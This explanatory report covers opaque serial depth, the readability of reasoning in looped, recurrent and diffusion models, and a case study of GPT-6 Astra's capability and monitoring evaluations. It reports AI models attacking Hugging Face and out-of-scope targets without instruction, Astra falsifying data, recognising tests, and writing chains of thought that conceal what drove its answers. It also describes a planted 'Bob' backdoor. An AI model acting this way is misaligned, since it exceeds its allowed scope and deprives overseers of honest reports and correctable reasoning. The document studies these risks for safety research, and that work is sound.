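Training on this task alone did find good solutions. Merrill and Sabharwal trained ordinary transformers with 6 to 24 layers on 100 million examples of the version with 60 arrangements. The length the models could track doubled with about every 4.8 layers added, close to the four in the formula. By the fitted line, 24 layers could track about 310 steps, while the formula guarantees only 16. A trained model can therefore far exceed a guarantee of this kind.

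The results also varied between studies. In a study by He and colleagues, transformers with 2, 4 and 8 layers could track about 8, 30 and 110 steps in one pass, whereas the line fitted by Merrill and Sabharwal gives about 31 steps for 8 layers. The two groups measured success somewhat differently, but a gap this large suggests that training details matter a great deal. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) reports that transformers seem to learn a largely separate solution for each list length, so success on short lists is weak evidence about longer ones.

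General-purpose models did much worse. He and colleagues gave Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion weights the same task in words, as a series of rotations of an object. Without a chain of thought, every model scored 3% or less, even on four rotations. A two-layer transformer trained for the task could track twice as many steps. The Qwen3 models did equally badly on a version that only requires addition, which fixed-depth circuits can do, so the theorem does not explain their failure. They had probably never learned to do this kind of calculation without writing out the steps.

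The negative theorems therefore apply to any trained model that meets their assumptions, but an evaluator has to test whether a model has learned what the positive theorems allow. The tests should include fine-tuning on the task, because an evaluator who used only prompts would have badly underestimated what a transformer can do with the swaps.

### Opaque serial depth

The theorems describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, but an evaluator needs a number for one planned model. In March 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed such a number, called opaque serial depth. They treat the model's whole computation in response to a prompt as one large circuit and mark the points that people can read, such as the tokens in its chain of thought. The opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path between readable points.

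Different circuits can compute the same function, so the definition uses the shallowest one. It allows only circuits whose size is polynomial in the number of weights. This rules out a vast table of every possible input and its answer, which would be shallow but impossible to build. Each gate either combines two numbers, for example by adding them, or applies a simple function to one number.

Finding the shallowest circuit is usually too hard, but any circuit that computes the function gives an upper bound. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that has one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output:

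1. In the first hidden layer, each unit multiplies the input by a weight (1 step) and replaces a negative result with zero (1 step). The depth so far is 2.
2. In the second hidden layer, each unit multiplies the four incoming values by weights, all at once (1 step). It adds the four products in pairs and then adds the two sums (2 steps), and again replaces a negative result with zero (1 step). This brings the depth to 6.
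3. The output unit multiplies four values by weights (1 step) and adds the products (2 steps), for a total depth of 9.

A layer with 4,096 units would need 12 steps to add its products, since 4,096 is 2¹². Depth therefore grows more slowly with the width of the layers than with their number.

The same method gives these upper bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models at their maximum text lengths:

| Model | Layers | Opaque serial depth, at most |
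|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 |

Each layer contributes between about 170 and 200 steps. Doubling the length of the text adds only 8 steps to the smallest model.

Working out these bounds by hand can take several hours, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues published a program that takes a few seconds and gives results about 28% higher. It needs the architecture but no trained weights. They used it to compare Gemma 3 12B, which has 48 layers, with a 28-layer mixture-of-experts transformer that uses a similar number of weights per token. The bounds were 11,268 for Gemma and 4,096 for the other model. They concluded that mixture-of-experts designs probably have less depth, but much of the difference comes from the number of layers, and another developer could build a deeper mixture-of-experts model.

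### How depth grows in different designs

In the next table, L is the number of layers, T the number of tokens and D the width (how many numbers represent each token). The formulas leave out constant factors, so they show how depth grows rather than its exact value.

| Design | Depth grows as | Longest unread path |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | L(log T + log D) | Up through the layers once |
| Recurrent network | (L + T) log D | Up through the layers and along the tokens |
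| Latent reasoning for K steps | K × L(log T + log D) | Up through the layers K times |
| Any model with lasting opaque memory | No bound | Through all earlier uses of the memory |

Doubling the length T of a text barely changes a transformer's depth, because it adds only one to log₂ T. In a recurrent network the state passes through every token, so doubling the length of a long text nearly doubles the depth.

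Latent reasoning adds more depth because the path can return to the first layer. COCONUT, a research design from Meta, feeds the internal numbers from its last layer back into the first layer in place of a token. Each step adds the depth of another full pass. A full-bandwidth transformer can do this across its entire text. It writes ordinary tokens and also passes internal numbers from each to the next, so a reader sees a normal chain of thought while a much longer calculation runs alongside it. The t × L path in Zhang's design is of the same general kind.

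If a model can save internal numbers and load them again in a later conversation, L, T and D don't limit its depth, because it can continue the same unread calculation in each new conversation. Memories in plain text don't have this effect.

### Which steps count as readable

A depth calculation depends heavily on which points count as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to decide: test whether people can use the content of a point to answer questions about the model's reasoning, or consider what training optimized that content to do. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, turn the idea about training into fixed rules. Most of them work at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, and they published the full paper in November after an earlier version in September. By their rules, an output is readable if it meets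 four conditions:

- The model first learned to produce that output by imitating material that people can understand, such as text, code or images.
- Virtually every token it can produce there got its meaning from that training or has a clear meaning of its own, such as a marker for the end of a text.
- The developer has not changed the model so that it treats the tokens as some other kind of data.
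- The developer has not trained the model by passing gradients, the signals that adjust weights, backwards through the tokens.

These rules exclude COCONUT and "abstract" chains of thought, in which a developer adds new tokens with no human meaning. They also exclude a model trained to convert its internal numbers into long passages of text and back again after every step. The passages might look like English, but they would be a code for the numbers, so Sheffield and colleagues would not count them as readable.

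The two groups disagree about some designs, including one in which the model passes on a weighted mixture of several possible tokens instead of choosing one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider the mixture readable because the model still uses familiar tokens, but Sheffield and colleagues do not, because the model never saw such mixtures in its initial training. Both groups count the drafts of a basic text diffusion model as readable, although Sheffield and colleagues assign a high depth to DiffusionGemma, which also passes internal numbers between drafts.

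An evaluator can apply the fixed rules before training starts, given the architecture, the training plan and how the company intends to run the model. However, the rules do not account for how ordinary reinforcement learning changes the text. Under these rules, a chain of thought still counts as readable even if it has gradually turned into gibberish, so a low depth does not guarantee that people can follow the model's reasoning.

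### A worked example

For a standard transformer, Sheffield and colleagues give the approximation

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17),

where L is the number of layers, d is the width and S is the length of the text in tokens. The logarithms come from adding long lists of numbers in pairs. The formula assumes that each layer can attend to the whole text and that its other dimensions have typical proportions.

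Suppose a company plans a transformer with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and a text length of 131,072 tokens. The base-2 logarithms of the width and text length are 13 and 17, so each layer contributes 4 × 13 + 17 + 17 = 86 steps. The company is also considering two variants.

| Design | Calculation | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the 60 layers runs once | 60 × 86 | 5,160 |
| 40 of the layers run three times | (20 + 120) × 86 | 12,040 |
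| 1,000 steps of latent reasoning | 1,000 × 5,160 | 5,160,000 |

Sheffield and colleagues found no open-weight reasoning model with a depth above 17,000. The looped variant is more than twice as deep as the standard one but still below 17,000. The version with latent reasoning has a depth about 300 times that figure.

The increase in depth from looping is still large compared with the usual rate of change. In open-weight models, depth has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of weights used for each token. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year and developers divide it between size and data in the usual way, depth would grow by about 22% a year. At that rate, ordinary scaling would take about four years to match this company's gain from running 40 layers three times.

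Whether a looped model stays near the known range also depends on which stored results each pass can use. In the usual version, each pass uses the results that the same pass produced for earlier tokens. Sheffield and colleagues point out that if passes share stored results, an early pass on a new token can use what a late pass calculated for the previous token. The unread path can then continue from token to token, and the depth grows in proportion to the length of the text. An evaluator who knew only that the model was looped could greatly underestimate its depth.

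The ceiling of 17,000 is not comparable with the 11,662 steps for the largest Gemma 3 model, because the two papers count gates differently. Sheffield and colleagues let a gate compute any function of two 32-bit numbers and allow up to 10²⁶ gates, so they can merge several operations into one gate and run others in parallel. For Gemma 3 1B they get 1,954 steps, less than half the 4,490 that Brown-Cohen and colleagues found. Their approximation gives 1,976, so it works well for at least that model.

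### A model that does not fit

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from China, has a much higher depth than similar transformers. Each of its 61 layers runs a small normalization procedure twice, with many repetitions each time. Each repetition needs the result of the one before, so they add about 200 steps per layer, or 12,200 in total. But they work on only 16 numbers at a time and use no learned weights, so they could hardly carry out a hidden plan. Sheffield and colleagues acknowledge that counting such steps is a flaw in their definition of depth.

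The flaw may explain only part of the model's high depth. By their account, the longest path is only 25% shorter without the normalization procedures. If the original path has at least 12,200 steps, at least 9,150 remain. The formula gives 5,246 for a standard transformer with 61 layers and the width and text length of the example above. An evaluator would want to know what the other steps do before dismissing the high depth figure.

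Kimi-K3 is harder to judge. It uses a form of linear attention related to state-space models, which adds moderately to its depth. Sheffield and colleagues consider the added depth somewhat concerning, but probably less so than the same depth from ordinary stacked layers. They would like a measure that gives more weight to paths involving more computation.

### What the number forecasts

Opaque serial depth limits how much step-by-step reasoning a model can do before some of it has to pass through text. This limit is most useful for forecasting loss of control. Sheffield and colleagues argue that many of the most worrying things a model could do secretly, such as plotting to run copies of itself without the company's knowledge, probably require planning over many dependent steps. A model with little depth would have to write parts of such a plan down, where a monitor might catch it. If the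 model could take 1,000 latent steps, the company could no longer count on any of the plan appearing in text.

Depth does not directly limit the length of a plan. The 60-layer transformer in the example has a depth of 5,160, but by the theorem about swaps, a 60-layer model could track 8,192 swaps without writing, because the swaps combine in pairs. Other plans might use up the available depth in a few dozen steps, since a single step could require many layers of calculation. An evaluator would have to study the structure of a particular task to know which case applies.

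A high depth does not show that a model reasons in secret. The Qwen3 models could not follow four rotations without writing, and a model with 1,000 latent steps might do very little with most of them. Depth also does not indicate whether a model has particular dangerous skills. Two models with the same architecture have the same depth even if one was trained on virology texts and the other on children's stories. For a forecast about biological weapons, their training data would matter far more than their depth.

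Evaluators could instead test directly what a model can do without a chain of thought. Such tests come closer to what they want to know, but they require a trained model and depend on good elicitation. Evaluators can calculate the depth before training, and it could help a company decide whether to run those tests on small versions of the model before building the large one.

### Reporting the depth

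Sheffield and colleagues want developers to track and publish the depth of their models, which a company could do without revealing its architecture. The result depends on how carefully someone looks for a shallow circuit, so they suggest that companies with secret designs report depth as a multiple of a well-known public model's, using the same method for both. The company in the example could say that its looped variant is 2.3 times as deep as a standard 60-layer transformer. OpenAI has already made a rough comparison of this kind between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-4.

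Outsiders would still have to trust the company's calculation. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) proposes that developers show qualified third parties the relevant details of the architecture and the model's unedited chains of thought. With enough detail, those third parties could calculate the depth themselves. They would also need to know the maximum number of loops or latent steps that the company allows in use, because the company could raise that limit after release and increase the depth without changing the weights.

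## Whether findings about inner mechanisms carry over to new designs

Researchers study the inner workings of trained models to find out what the models have learned to do, which a design's depth doesn't show. A mechanistic account explains an ability by identifying the parts of a model that produce it and the steps they carry out. If different designs learn the same mechanisms from the same text, evaluators have a good reason to use the record of transformers when they forecast what a new architecture will do. In Norton's terms, the shared mechanism would be the fact that supports the comparison.

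### Induction heads

Suppose a text mentions an unfamiliar person, Vernon Tolliver, and "Vernon" appears again a page later. A transformer can predict "Tolliver" using two attention heads, units that control which earlier tokens affect the current one. A head in an early layer adds a trace of each token to the next, so "Tolliver" carries a trace of "Vernon". When "Vernon" appears again, a head in a later layer matches it to that trace and raises the probability of "Tolliver". Researchers call the later head an induction head.

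Olsson and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, found that induction heads form abruptly during training, just as the model becomes much better at learning from context. They measured this ability by how much lower a model's loss is on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. Of the 34 transformers they studied, every one with more than one layer improved abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training (Kendiukhov, 2025, *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*). The difference in loss rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4. A difference of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability late in the text as early on.

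The two changes could have had a common cause. Olsson and colleagues checked that no scheduled change in the training settings happened at that point, and they saw the same jump when they trained some small models on different text. They also altered the architecture so that a single layer could perform the function of both heads. One-layer models then learned from context, which they otherwise never do, and deeper models made the jump earlier. An evaluator would like to make the same kind of prediction about a new design, by showing that a change makes some mechanism easier to form and that an ability follows.

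The account also explains why, after the jump, a model gets worse at predicting a token if the word before it was followed by something else earlier in the text. If a novel about Vernon Tolliver introduces Vernon Pike in the last chapter, the induction head will raise the probability of "Tolliver" when the next word is "Pike".

Later work suggests that the jump is less sudden inside the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes controlled experiments in which many heads took on this behaviour gradually, and only their combined effect was sudden. An evaluator watching any one head would have seen nothing unusual. Induction heads also do something quite simple, and nobody appears to have a comparable account of an ability as complicated as planning a cyberattack.

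### Transformer tools on recurrent models

Researchers have mostly used transformers to develop methods for studying models' inner mechanisms. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) tests three of these methods on Mamba and RWKV models with up to 7 billion weights. The closest comparison is between a Mamba model with 2.8 billion weights and BTLM, a transformer of similar size trained on the same text.

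Steering adds a fixed set of numbers to a model's internal numbers to make some behaviour more or less likely. It changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in BTLM, and had almost no effect on some behaviours, such as flattering the user, in either model. The tuned lens uses the numbers at each layer to predict the next token. Its predictions improved from layer to layer, as they do in transformers.

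The remaining experiment is the most relevant to safety. Paulo and colleagues trained models to answer incorrectly whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They then fitted probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal numbers as input, using only easy questions that mentioned "Alice", and tested whether the probes could recover the right answers to hard questions that mentioned "Bob". On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, one probe averaged 0.78 on Mamba and 0.75 on the transformer. A related method for detecting that "Bob" had changed the model's behaviour did slightly worse on Mamba (0.82) than on the transformer (0.85).

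An evaluator could therefore reasonably start with these tools on a small version of a new design. But the researchers had to refit each tool for every model, so a probe built for a transformer would need to be refitted for the new design. They also left out circuit-tracing tools, so their results don't show whether the models work the same way.

### Features and circuits in transformers and Mamba

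*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) compared what the two kinds of model learn, using Pythia, a transformer with 160 million weights, and a Mamba model with 130 million, both trained on the same text. Individual units in the two models did not correspond, so the researchers trained sparse autoencoders, extra networks that break a model's internal numbers into thousands of features. Each feature is zero most of the time and ideally stands for one thing, such as a closing bracket. For every Pythia feature, the researchers looked for the Mamba feature that rose and fell most closely with it over a million tokens.

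| Pythia's features compared with | Average correlation of the best match |
|---|---|
| Features from a second autoencoder on the same model | 0.81 |
| Features of a Pythia model trained from a different random start | 0.76 |
| Mamba's features | 0.74 |

Switching to Mamba lowered the agreement by only 0.02 more than training Pythia again did. Matching features also tended to lie at the same relative depth in both models.

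The best matches were mostly simple features that respond to single tokens. For more complex features, the correlation usually fell between 0.3 and 0.8. Complex features also matched less well between the two Pythia models, which share an architecture, so differences in architecture don't fully explain the weaker matches. A dangerous capability probably depends on complex features, where this evidence is weakest. Wang and colleagues add that autoencoders miss some features, and that rare features might differ more between designs.

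Wang and colleagues also looked for the mechanism that predicts "Tolliver" after a second "Vernon". Mamba has no attention heads, but it uses much the same method. In one layer, it joins "Vernon" to "Tolliver" using a component that blends neighbouring tokens, and writes the pair into its running state. It can then retrieve the pair when it reaches the second "Vernon". Mamba writes the pair one token late, when it processes the word after "Tolliver", and the researchers do not know why. Someone who had studied only transformers could have predicted the ability and roughly how it works, but would have looked for the mechanism in the wrong place.

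*Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports much less agreement. It compared circuits in Mamba and a transformer and found a similarity of 0.78 in their activity but only 0.23 in their function, and only 5% of features were transferable. These results can both be right, because two features can respond to the same text and have different effects. For example, a feature that responds to passwords could help a transformer retrieve an earlier password but help Mamba store it in its running state. The activity of the two features would be closely correlated despite this difference.

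### Mechanisms inside looped models

Looped models seem to do much of what ordinary transformers do. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, examined four of them on 256 school mathematics problems. An ordinary transformer goes through stages such as mixing information between tokens in some layers and refining its prediction in the last ones. The looped models mostly repeated such stages on every pass through the loop. Ouro, trained with loops from the start, had a mixing pattern close to that of the Llama transformers. Huginn's pattern matched no known ordinary transformer, perhaps because it rescales its internal numbers at every layer.

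Blayney and colleagues also found that three of the four models settle over repeated passes, meaning that each layer produces nearly the same numbers every time. The fourth, Ouro, keeps drifting. Their early evidence suggests that models that don't settle fail when run for more passes than in training. If this holds up, evaluators could use it to forecast what happens when a company raises the number of passes after release.

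*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) shows how a familiar tool can give misleading results on a looped model. The Jacobian lens estimates how a change at one layer would affect a later one, and uses that estimate to translate internal numbers into words. Wang and Reid applied it to two looped models, Ouro and Huginn, and an ordinary transformer, Qwen3.6-27B. One prompt asked about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot", so the model had to work out "Italy". With the standard lens, they saw only punctuation in Ouro's first three passes. When they fitted a separate lens for each pass, "Italy" appeared from the second pass onwards. An evaluator using the standard lens could have concluded that the first three passes did almost nothing.

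Interventions also had to change for the looped model, Ouro. Wang and Reid replaced one concept with another partway through the computation and checked whether the answer changed to match. This worked 42% of the time on Qwen. On Ouro, it worked 38% of the time when they maintained the replacement through the last three passes, but only 21% when they made it in the second pass alone, because later passes rebuilt the original concept. A safeguard that works in a standard transformer by suppressing a dangerous idea at one point might therefore fail in a looped model.

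In every design, the lens detects only information that currently affects the next token, so it could miss a plan that a model is holding for later. The three models differ in size and training as well as architecture, so looping may not explain all of the differences between them.

Researchers can also fail to find readable reasoning because of the tool they use. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied simpler lenses to Huginn and found little sign of a readable chain of reasoning. Wang and Reid later used their adapted lens to read the answer "Tokyo" by the third of Huginn's sixteen passes. An evaluator who wants to know how the model reached that answer would need more than the answer itself.

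### Reading latent steps

Two small research designs, COCONUT and a similar method called CODI, allow a more direct test because their latent steps are supposed to replace written ones. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) studied both, using base models with up to about a billion weights and six latent steps before each answer. On two sets of logic puzzles, the models nearly always gave the same answer without any latent steps, so they made little use of those steps for reasoning.

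On arithmetic problems, the models did need the steps. Dilgren and Wiegreffe translated each step into its ten most likely tokens and searched for the numbers in a known correct solution. They found a complete solution in 65% to 93% of the problems the models got right, and in 24% to 36% of those they got wrong. Solutions from other problems turned up only 2% to 8% of the time, so the search was not simply matching any solution it was given.

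These latent reasoning models seem to do sums much as a person would write them out, but their developers had trained them on written solutions. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that a model that learned latent reasoning during its initial training might be much harder to interpret.

### DiffusionGemma

The most thorough study of a new design's inner workings is *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026). It compares a diffusion language model that Google DeepMind released in June 2026 with Gemma 4 26B A4B, the ordinary model whose architecture DiffusionGemma adapts.

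DiffusionGemma writes in blocks of 256 tokens. It starts with random tokens and revises the whole block in up to 48 steps, usually stopping after 12 to 16. At each step it calculates probabilities for every position, keeps the most certain tokens, and replaces the rest with random ones. It also passes on a set of internal numbers for each position, which blend all the possible tokens according to their probabilities. Once a block is finished, the model adds it to the prompt and begins another.

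A reader can follow the draft tokens but not the blended numbers, and counting those numbers as unreadable greatly raises the model's opaque serial depth. Engels and colleagues calculated these upper bounds with the program that Brown-Cohen and colleagues had published:

| Model | Opaque serial depth, at most |
|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 |
| DiffusionGemma, if people can read what passes between steps | 23,571 |
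| DiffusionGemma, if they cannot | 608,016 |

DiffusionGemma is therefore either 1.1 or 28.6 times as deep as Gemma. (The larger figure assumes all 48 steps, so the usual depth would be about a third of it.)

To find out which figure is fairer, the researchers restricted the blended numbers to tokens with a probability above 3% at each position. DiffusionGemma did as well as before on tests of programming, mathematics and science. The researchers then examined the remaining tokens in answers to 800 real user prompts. Even in the first steps, more than 85% of these tokens matched or resembled a token that ended up at the same position or within ten places of it. Most of the information passed between steps is therefore a guess at the final text.

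Engels and colleagues also tested whether a monitor, a separate AI model, could learn about the reasoning from the finished text. In some tests they changed the prompt in ways that altered the model's behaviour, and the monitor had to work out what had caused the change. In others, every solution had to use one of a few known methods, and the monitor had to find evidence of one. The two models were about equally easy to monitor in these tests.

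This result has important gaps. One set of tasks tested whether a monitor would notice misbehaviour, but DiffusionGemma never misbehaved on it, so the researchers could make no comparison. The answers also ran over many blocks, and information passes from one block to the next only as text, much as in an ordinary chain of thought. A model that did all its reasoning within one block might be harder to monitor.

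In some examples, DiffusionGemma's finished text does not reveal its reasoning. Engels and colleagues gave the model a number sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, and told it to write "Gold" in place of a final digit 3. In some runs it wrote the 3, used it to calculate the later terms, and then replaced it with "Gold", so a digit necessary for the answer appeared only in the drafts. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an ordinary language model, could not do this task without a chain of thought. Evaluators who read only the final text and assumed that the model worked from left to right could miss both the reasoning and the ability behind it.

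Engels and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to later models. DiffusionGemma builds its blended numbers from the numbers for ordinary tokens, which probably helps keep them readable. A model without that step, or one trained with much more reinforcement learning on final results, could develop a code that is far harder for people to read. The researchers cannot tell whether the readability comes from the architecture or from how Google trained the model, so they want developers to repeat the tests on each new model.

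### Watching a mechanism form

If a mechanism forms before the ability it supports, evaluators could get some warning by monitoring the training run. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reviews attempts to do this. The most complete one used small networks that learned to add numbers as on a clock face. These networks first memorize their examples and only much later start to get new sums right. Researchers worked out the mechanism the finished network used to add, then looked for it in copies saved earlier in training. The mechanism had been growing steadily while scores on new sums stayed flat.

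One explanation of this delay is that memorizing competes with the general method. From this, researchers predicted that a network that had learned the general method would go back to memorizing if they trained it further on too few examples, and experiments confirmed this.

Researchers have found similar signs in language models. In one kind of model, attention patterns that follow grammar appeared before scores on a grammar test improved, and suppressing the patterns delayed the improvement. In another experiment, circuits for recalling facts formed during a period of little progress, just before the model began to learn facts quickly.

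But in nearly all of these cases, the researchers already knew what the finished mechanism looked like. *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that such warning signs need tests in which researchers predict a change before it happens. With a new architecture, there is no finished large model to study first. A developer could identify the mechanism in a small version and watch for it in the large one, but this would work only if both versions used the same mechanism.

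The models in this research are also small. One technique for tracking how heads specialize has worked only on toy models, including a two-layer transformer. Other forecasts don't use inner mechanisms. One used general signs from training, such as how varied a model's outputs were, to predict whether the model would start exploiting flaws in its reward, and it scored 0.82 on the same scale as the probes. Separate training runs of the same model usually develop abilities at similar stages, but some differ substantially, and a company may train its largest model only once.

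### What shared training can support

The models in these comparisons probably resemble one another because they learned to predict similar text. Any design that does this well has to recognize punctuation, remember facts and copy names from earlier in a passage. In an experiment described in the same review, researchers removed text related to biological hazards from the training data of models with 6.9 billion weights, and the models did not acquire that knowledge. This supports the explanation as it applies to facts, and it supports using transformers trained on the same text to forecast what a new model will know.

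Transformers are a weaker precedent for long tasks. The exceptions in these studies mostly concern how information moves and how long it lasts. For example, Ouro rebuilds a concept on each pass, and DiffusionGemma revises a number it has already used. A long cyberattack depends on both how information moves and how long it lasts. Further training could also make designs less alike. Wang and Reid repeated their tests on a version of Ouro that had extra training on worked reasoning examples and found mostly the same patterns, but that training was much milder than the reinforcement learning that leading companies use.

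None of this research has yet forecast a dangerous capability in a new frontier design. A developer could start with one component of such a capability, such as keeping track of which stolen account controls which machine. Researchers would find the mechanism for this in small transformers and small looped models, and use it to predict how many changes of control each design can follow as it grows. They would then publish the predicted number for the large looped model before training it.

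## The case of GPT-6 Astra and its recurrent depth

On 1 September 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, used recurrent depth, meaning that it loops through some of its layers. If the report is right, evaluators had to judge a leading model with this design when nearly all their experience was with models without it. OpenAI released Astra two days later with a long set of test results, so forecasters can compare what each of their methods would have predicted with what the model did.

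### The report and OpenAI's reply

Hashim (2026) writes in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that the report came from an anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development. "Neuralese" is a nickname for reasoning in a form that people cannot read. Some safety researchers had long feared that competition would push companies towards it, because writing out thoughts in English is inefficient.

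Ryan Greenblatt, who worked with Sheffield on opaque serial depth, said that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Kahn collected other reactions. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, thought that, if the report was true, OpenAI had apparently crossed one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, called the move "potentially reckless". He pointed to an incident in July, when several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face without being told to. Reading the models' chains of thought was one of the few ways investigators could work out what had happened. Several experts, including Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

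OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of Astra's computation "is within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. He added that monitoring chains of thought might become harder, but for reasons unrelated to changes in architecture, and promised more details later. Kahn reports that Pachocki and several colleagues said OpenAI had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. When Hashim's publication asked for more, OpenAI referred it back to Pachocki's post. Davies and Bearman, whose paper covers events up to October, write that OpenAI "has not categorically confirmed" the looped design. OpenAI has therefore given a limit on depth, but no description of the architecture that outsiders could check.

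Comparing Astra's depth with GPT-4's may understate the increase. Sheffield and colleagues think it plausible that OpenAI's best models before Astra were about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as they were. OpenAI has not published the architecture of GPT-4, Astra or Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so the numbers in this example are invented. If GPT-4 had a depth of 5,000 and Sol had 3,500, a depth of 9,900 for Astra would be within a factor of two of GPT-4's but 2.8 times Sol's.

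### The tests of dangerous capabilities

The main results are in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the three areas of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and mostly compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity, a level none of its earlier models had reached. The company's experts gave the model an initial goal, web access and up to 64 sub-agents, and deliberately offered it no ideas. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and had a working attack after 29 hours. The experts then realized that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections and asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also gained higher privileges on a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

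In biology and chemistry, OpenAI treated Astra as High, the level at which a model can meaningfully help novices create known threats. Astra passed thresholds based on experts' scores in three of four tests of laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, but one of them only when OpenAI counted refusals as correct. It fell short on all four tests for the Critical level, in which a model must predict how proteins and viruses behave. In AI self-improvement, OpenAI rated Astra below High. It scored 78% on 41 real bugs that had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix, which was below the company's threshold.

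Outside evaluators also tested the model. Irregular, a security company, ran cyber tests, and SecureBio ran biological ones. The table combines some of their results with OpenAI's.

| Test | Evaluator | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting flaws in 22 software components | OpenAI | 1 | 10 |
| Reverse-engineering programs, best of four tries | OpenAI | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| 226 challenges on real software and hardware | Irregular | 34 | 86 |
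| Long cyber operations, average success | Irregular | 27% | 59% |
| Rebuilding biological AI models from published papers | SecureBio | 69% | 83% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | SecureBio | 66.5% | 65.9% |
| Predicting which altered virus shells assemble (rank correlation) | OpenAI | 0.529 | 0.528 |

Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, although OpenAI's experts had watched the model succeed. Irregular's result seems to conflict with the Critical rating, but Irregular worked without internet access, and its targets may have been harder.

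Astra improved greatly on tasks with many dependent steps, including a biological one, but hardly at all on some tests of biological knowledge and prediction. This is roughly the pattern we would expect if looping helps with long chains of reasoning but not with stored facts. However, reinforcement learning on programming tasks could produce much the same pattern without loops, so the results do little to favour one explanation over the other.

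The card's short section on data and training does not describe the model's architecture or size. Architecture comes up in the section on monitoring, where OpenAI discusses Astra's greater ability to control what it writes in its chain of thought. The company is "quite confident" that architectural changes did not cause the increase, but does not describe its evidence. An outside reader could not have used the card to forecast what a second looped model would do.

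Outside testers also measured Astra's tendencies. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) placed the model in simulated hacking contests in which someone seemed to have left the internet connected by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the contest in 60 of 499 runs when the rules did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when the rules more clearly excluded it. In a test by Apollo Research, a company that studies deception by AI models, Astra falsified data in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for Sol. But in 41% of samples at a high reasoning setting, Astra's chain of thought showed that it suspected a test, so Apollo did not consider Astra's good behaviour strong evidence.

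### When OpenAI learned that Astra was dangerous

OpenAI discovered Astra's cyber capability by testing it. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI's notice from before the release, explained that expert assessments and a few days of internal evaluations had shown big advances. The night before the notice, staff had concluded that they could no longer rule out the Critical level.

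OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company then delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards. It had already paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, and it held back some larger runs for future versions until 28 August. It confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. By then it had built a new test, because Astra's perfect score on an older one might have come partly from memory. The new test used 20 serious flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine that had become public too recently for Astra to have learned about them in training.

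The first warning therefore came after some of Astra's development was finished, although the framework requires safeguards for Critical models during development. OpenAI may have made private forecasts before training, but if so, they did not lead it to announce a possible Critical rating earlier.

### Why Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor

OpenAI found that Astra's chain of thought is less informative to monitors than Sol's, even in tests that don't instruct the model to hide anything. In these tests, a separate monitor model answers a question about how Astra carried out a task, such as whether a hint in the prompt changed its answer. The score combines the monitor's accuracy on cases where the correct answer is yes with its accuracy on cases where it is no. If a monitor were right in 80% of the yes cases and 90% of the no cases, the product would be 0.72.

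OpenAI plots the scores against the length of the text that the model produced, and sums up the averages in words.

| What the monitor sees | Astra's score compared with Sol's |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought | Lower at most lengths, with a smaller gap for long chains |
| Chain of thought, actions and answers | Significantly lower at most lengths |
| Actions and answers | Higher |

Most of the gap in the first row is because Astra writes less. Its chains of thought are shorter, more of them are empty or nearly empty, and they often leave out the evidence the monitor needs. At the medium reasoning setting, where Astra's chains are much shorter than Sol's, it did worse in almost every test. On two tests, Astra still did worse when the chains were equally long. In one of them, which involved health questions, a change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but its written reasoning gave an argument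 that looked independent of the change.

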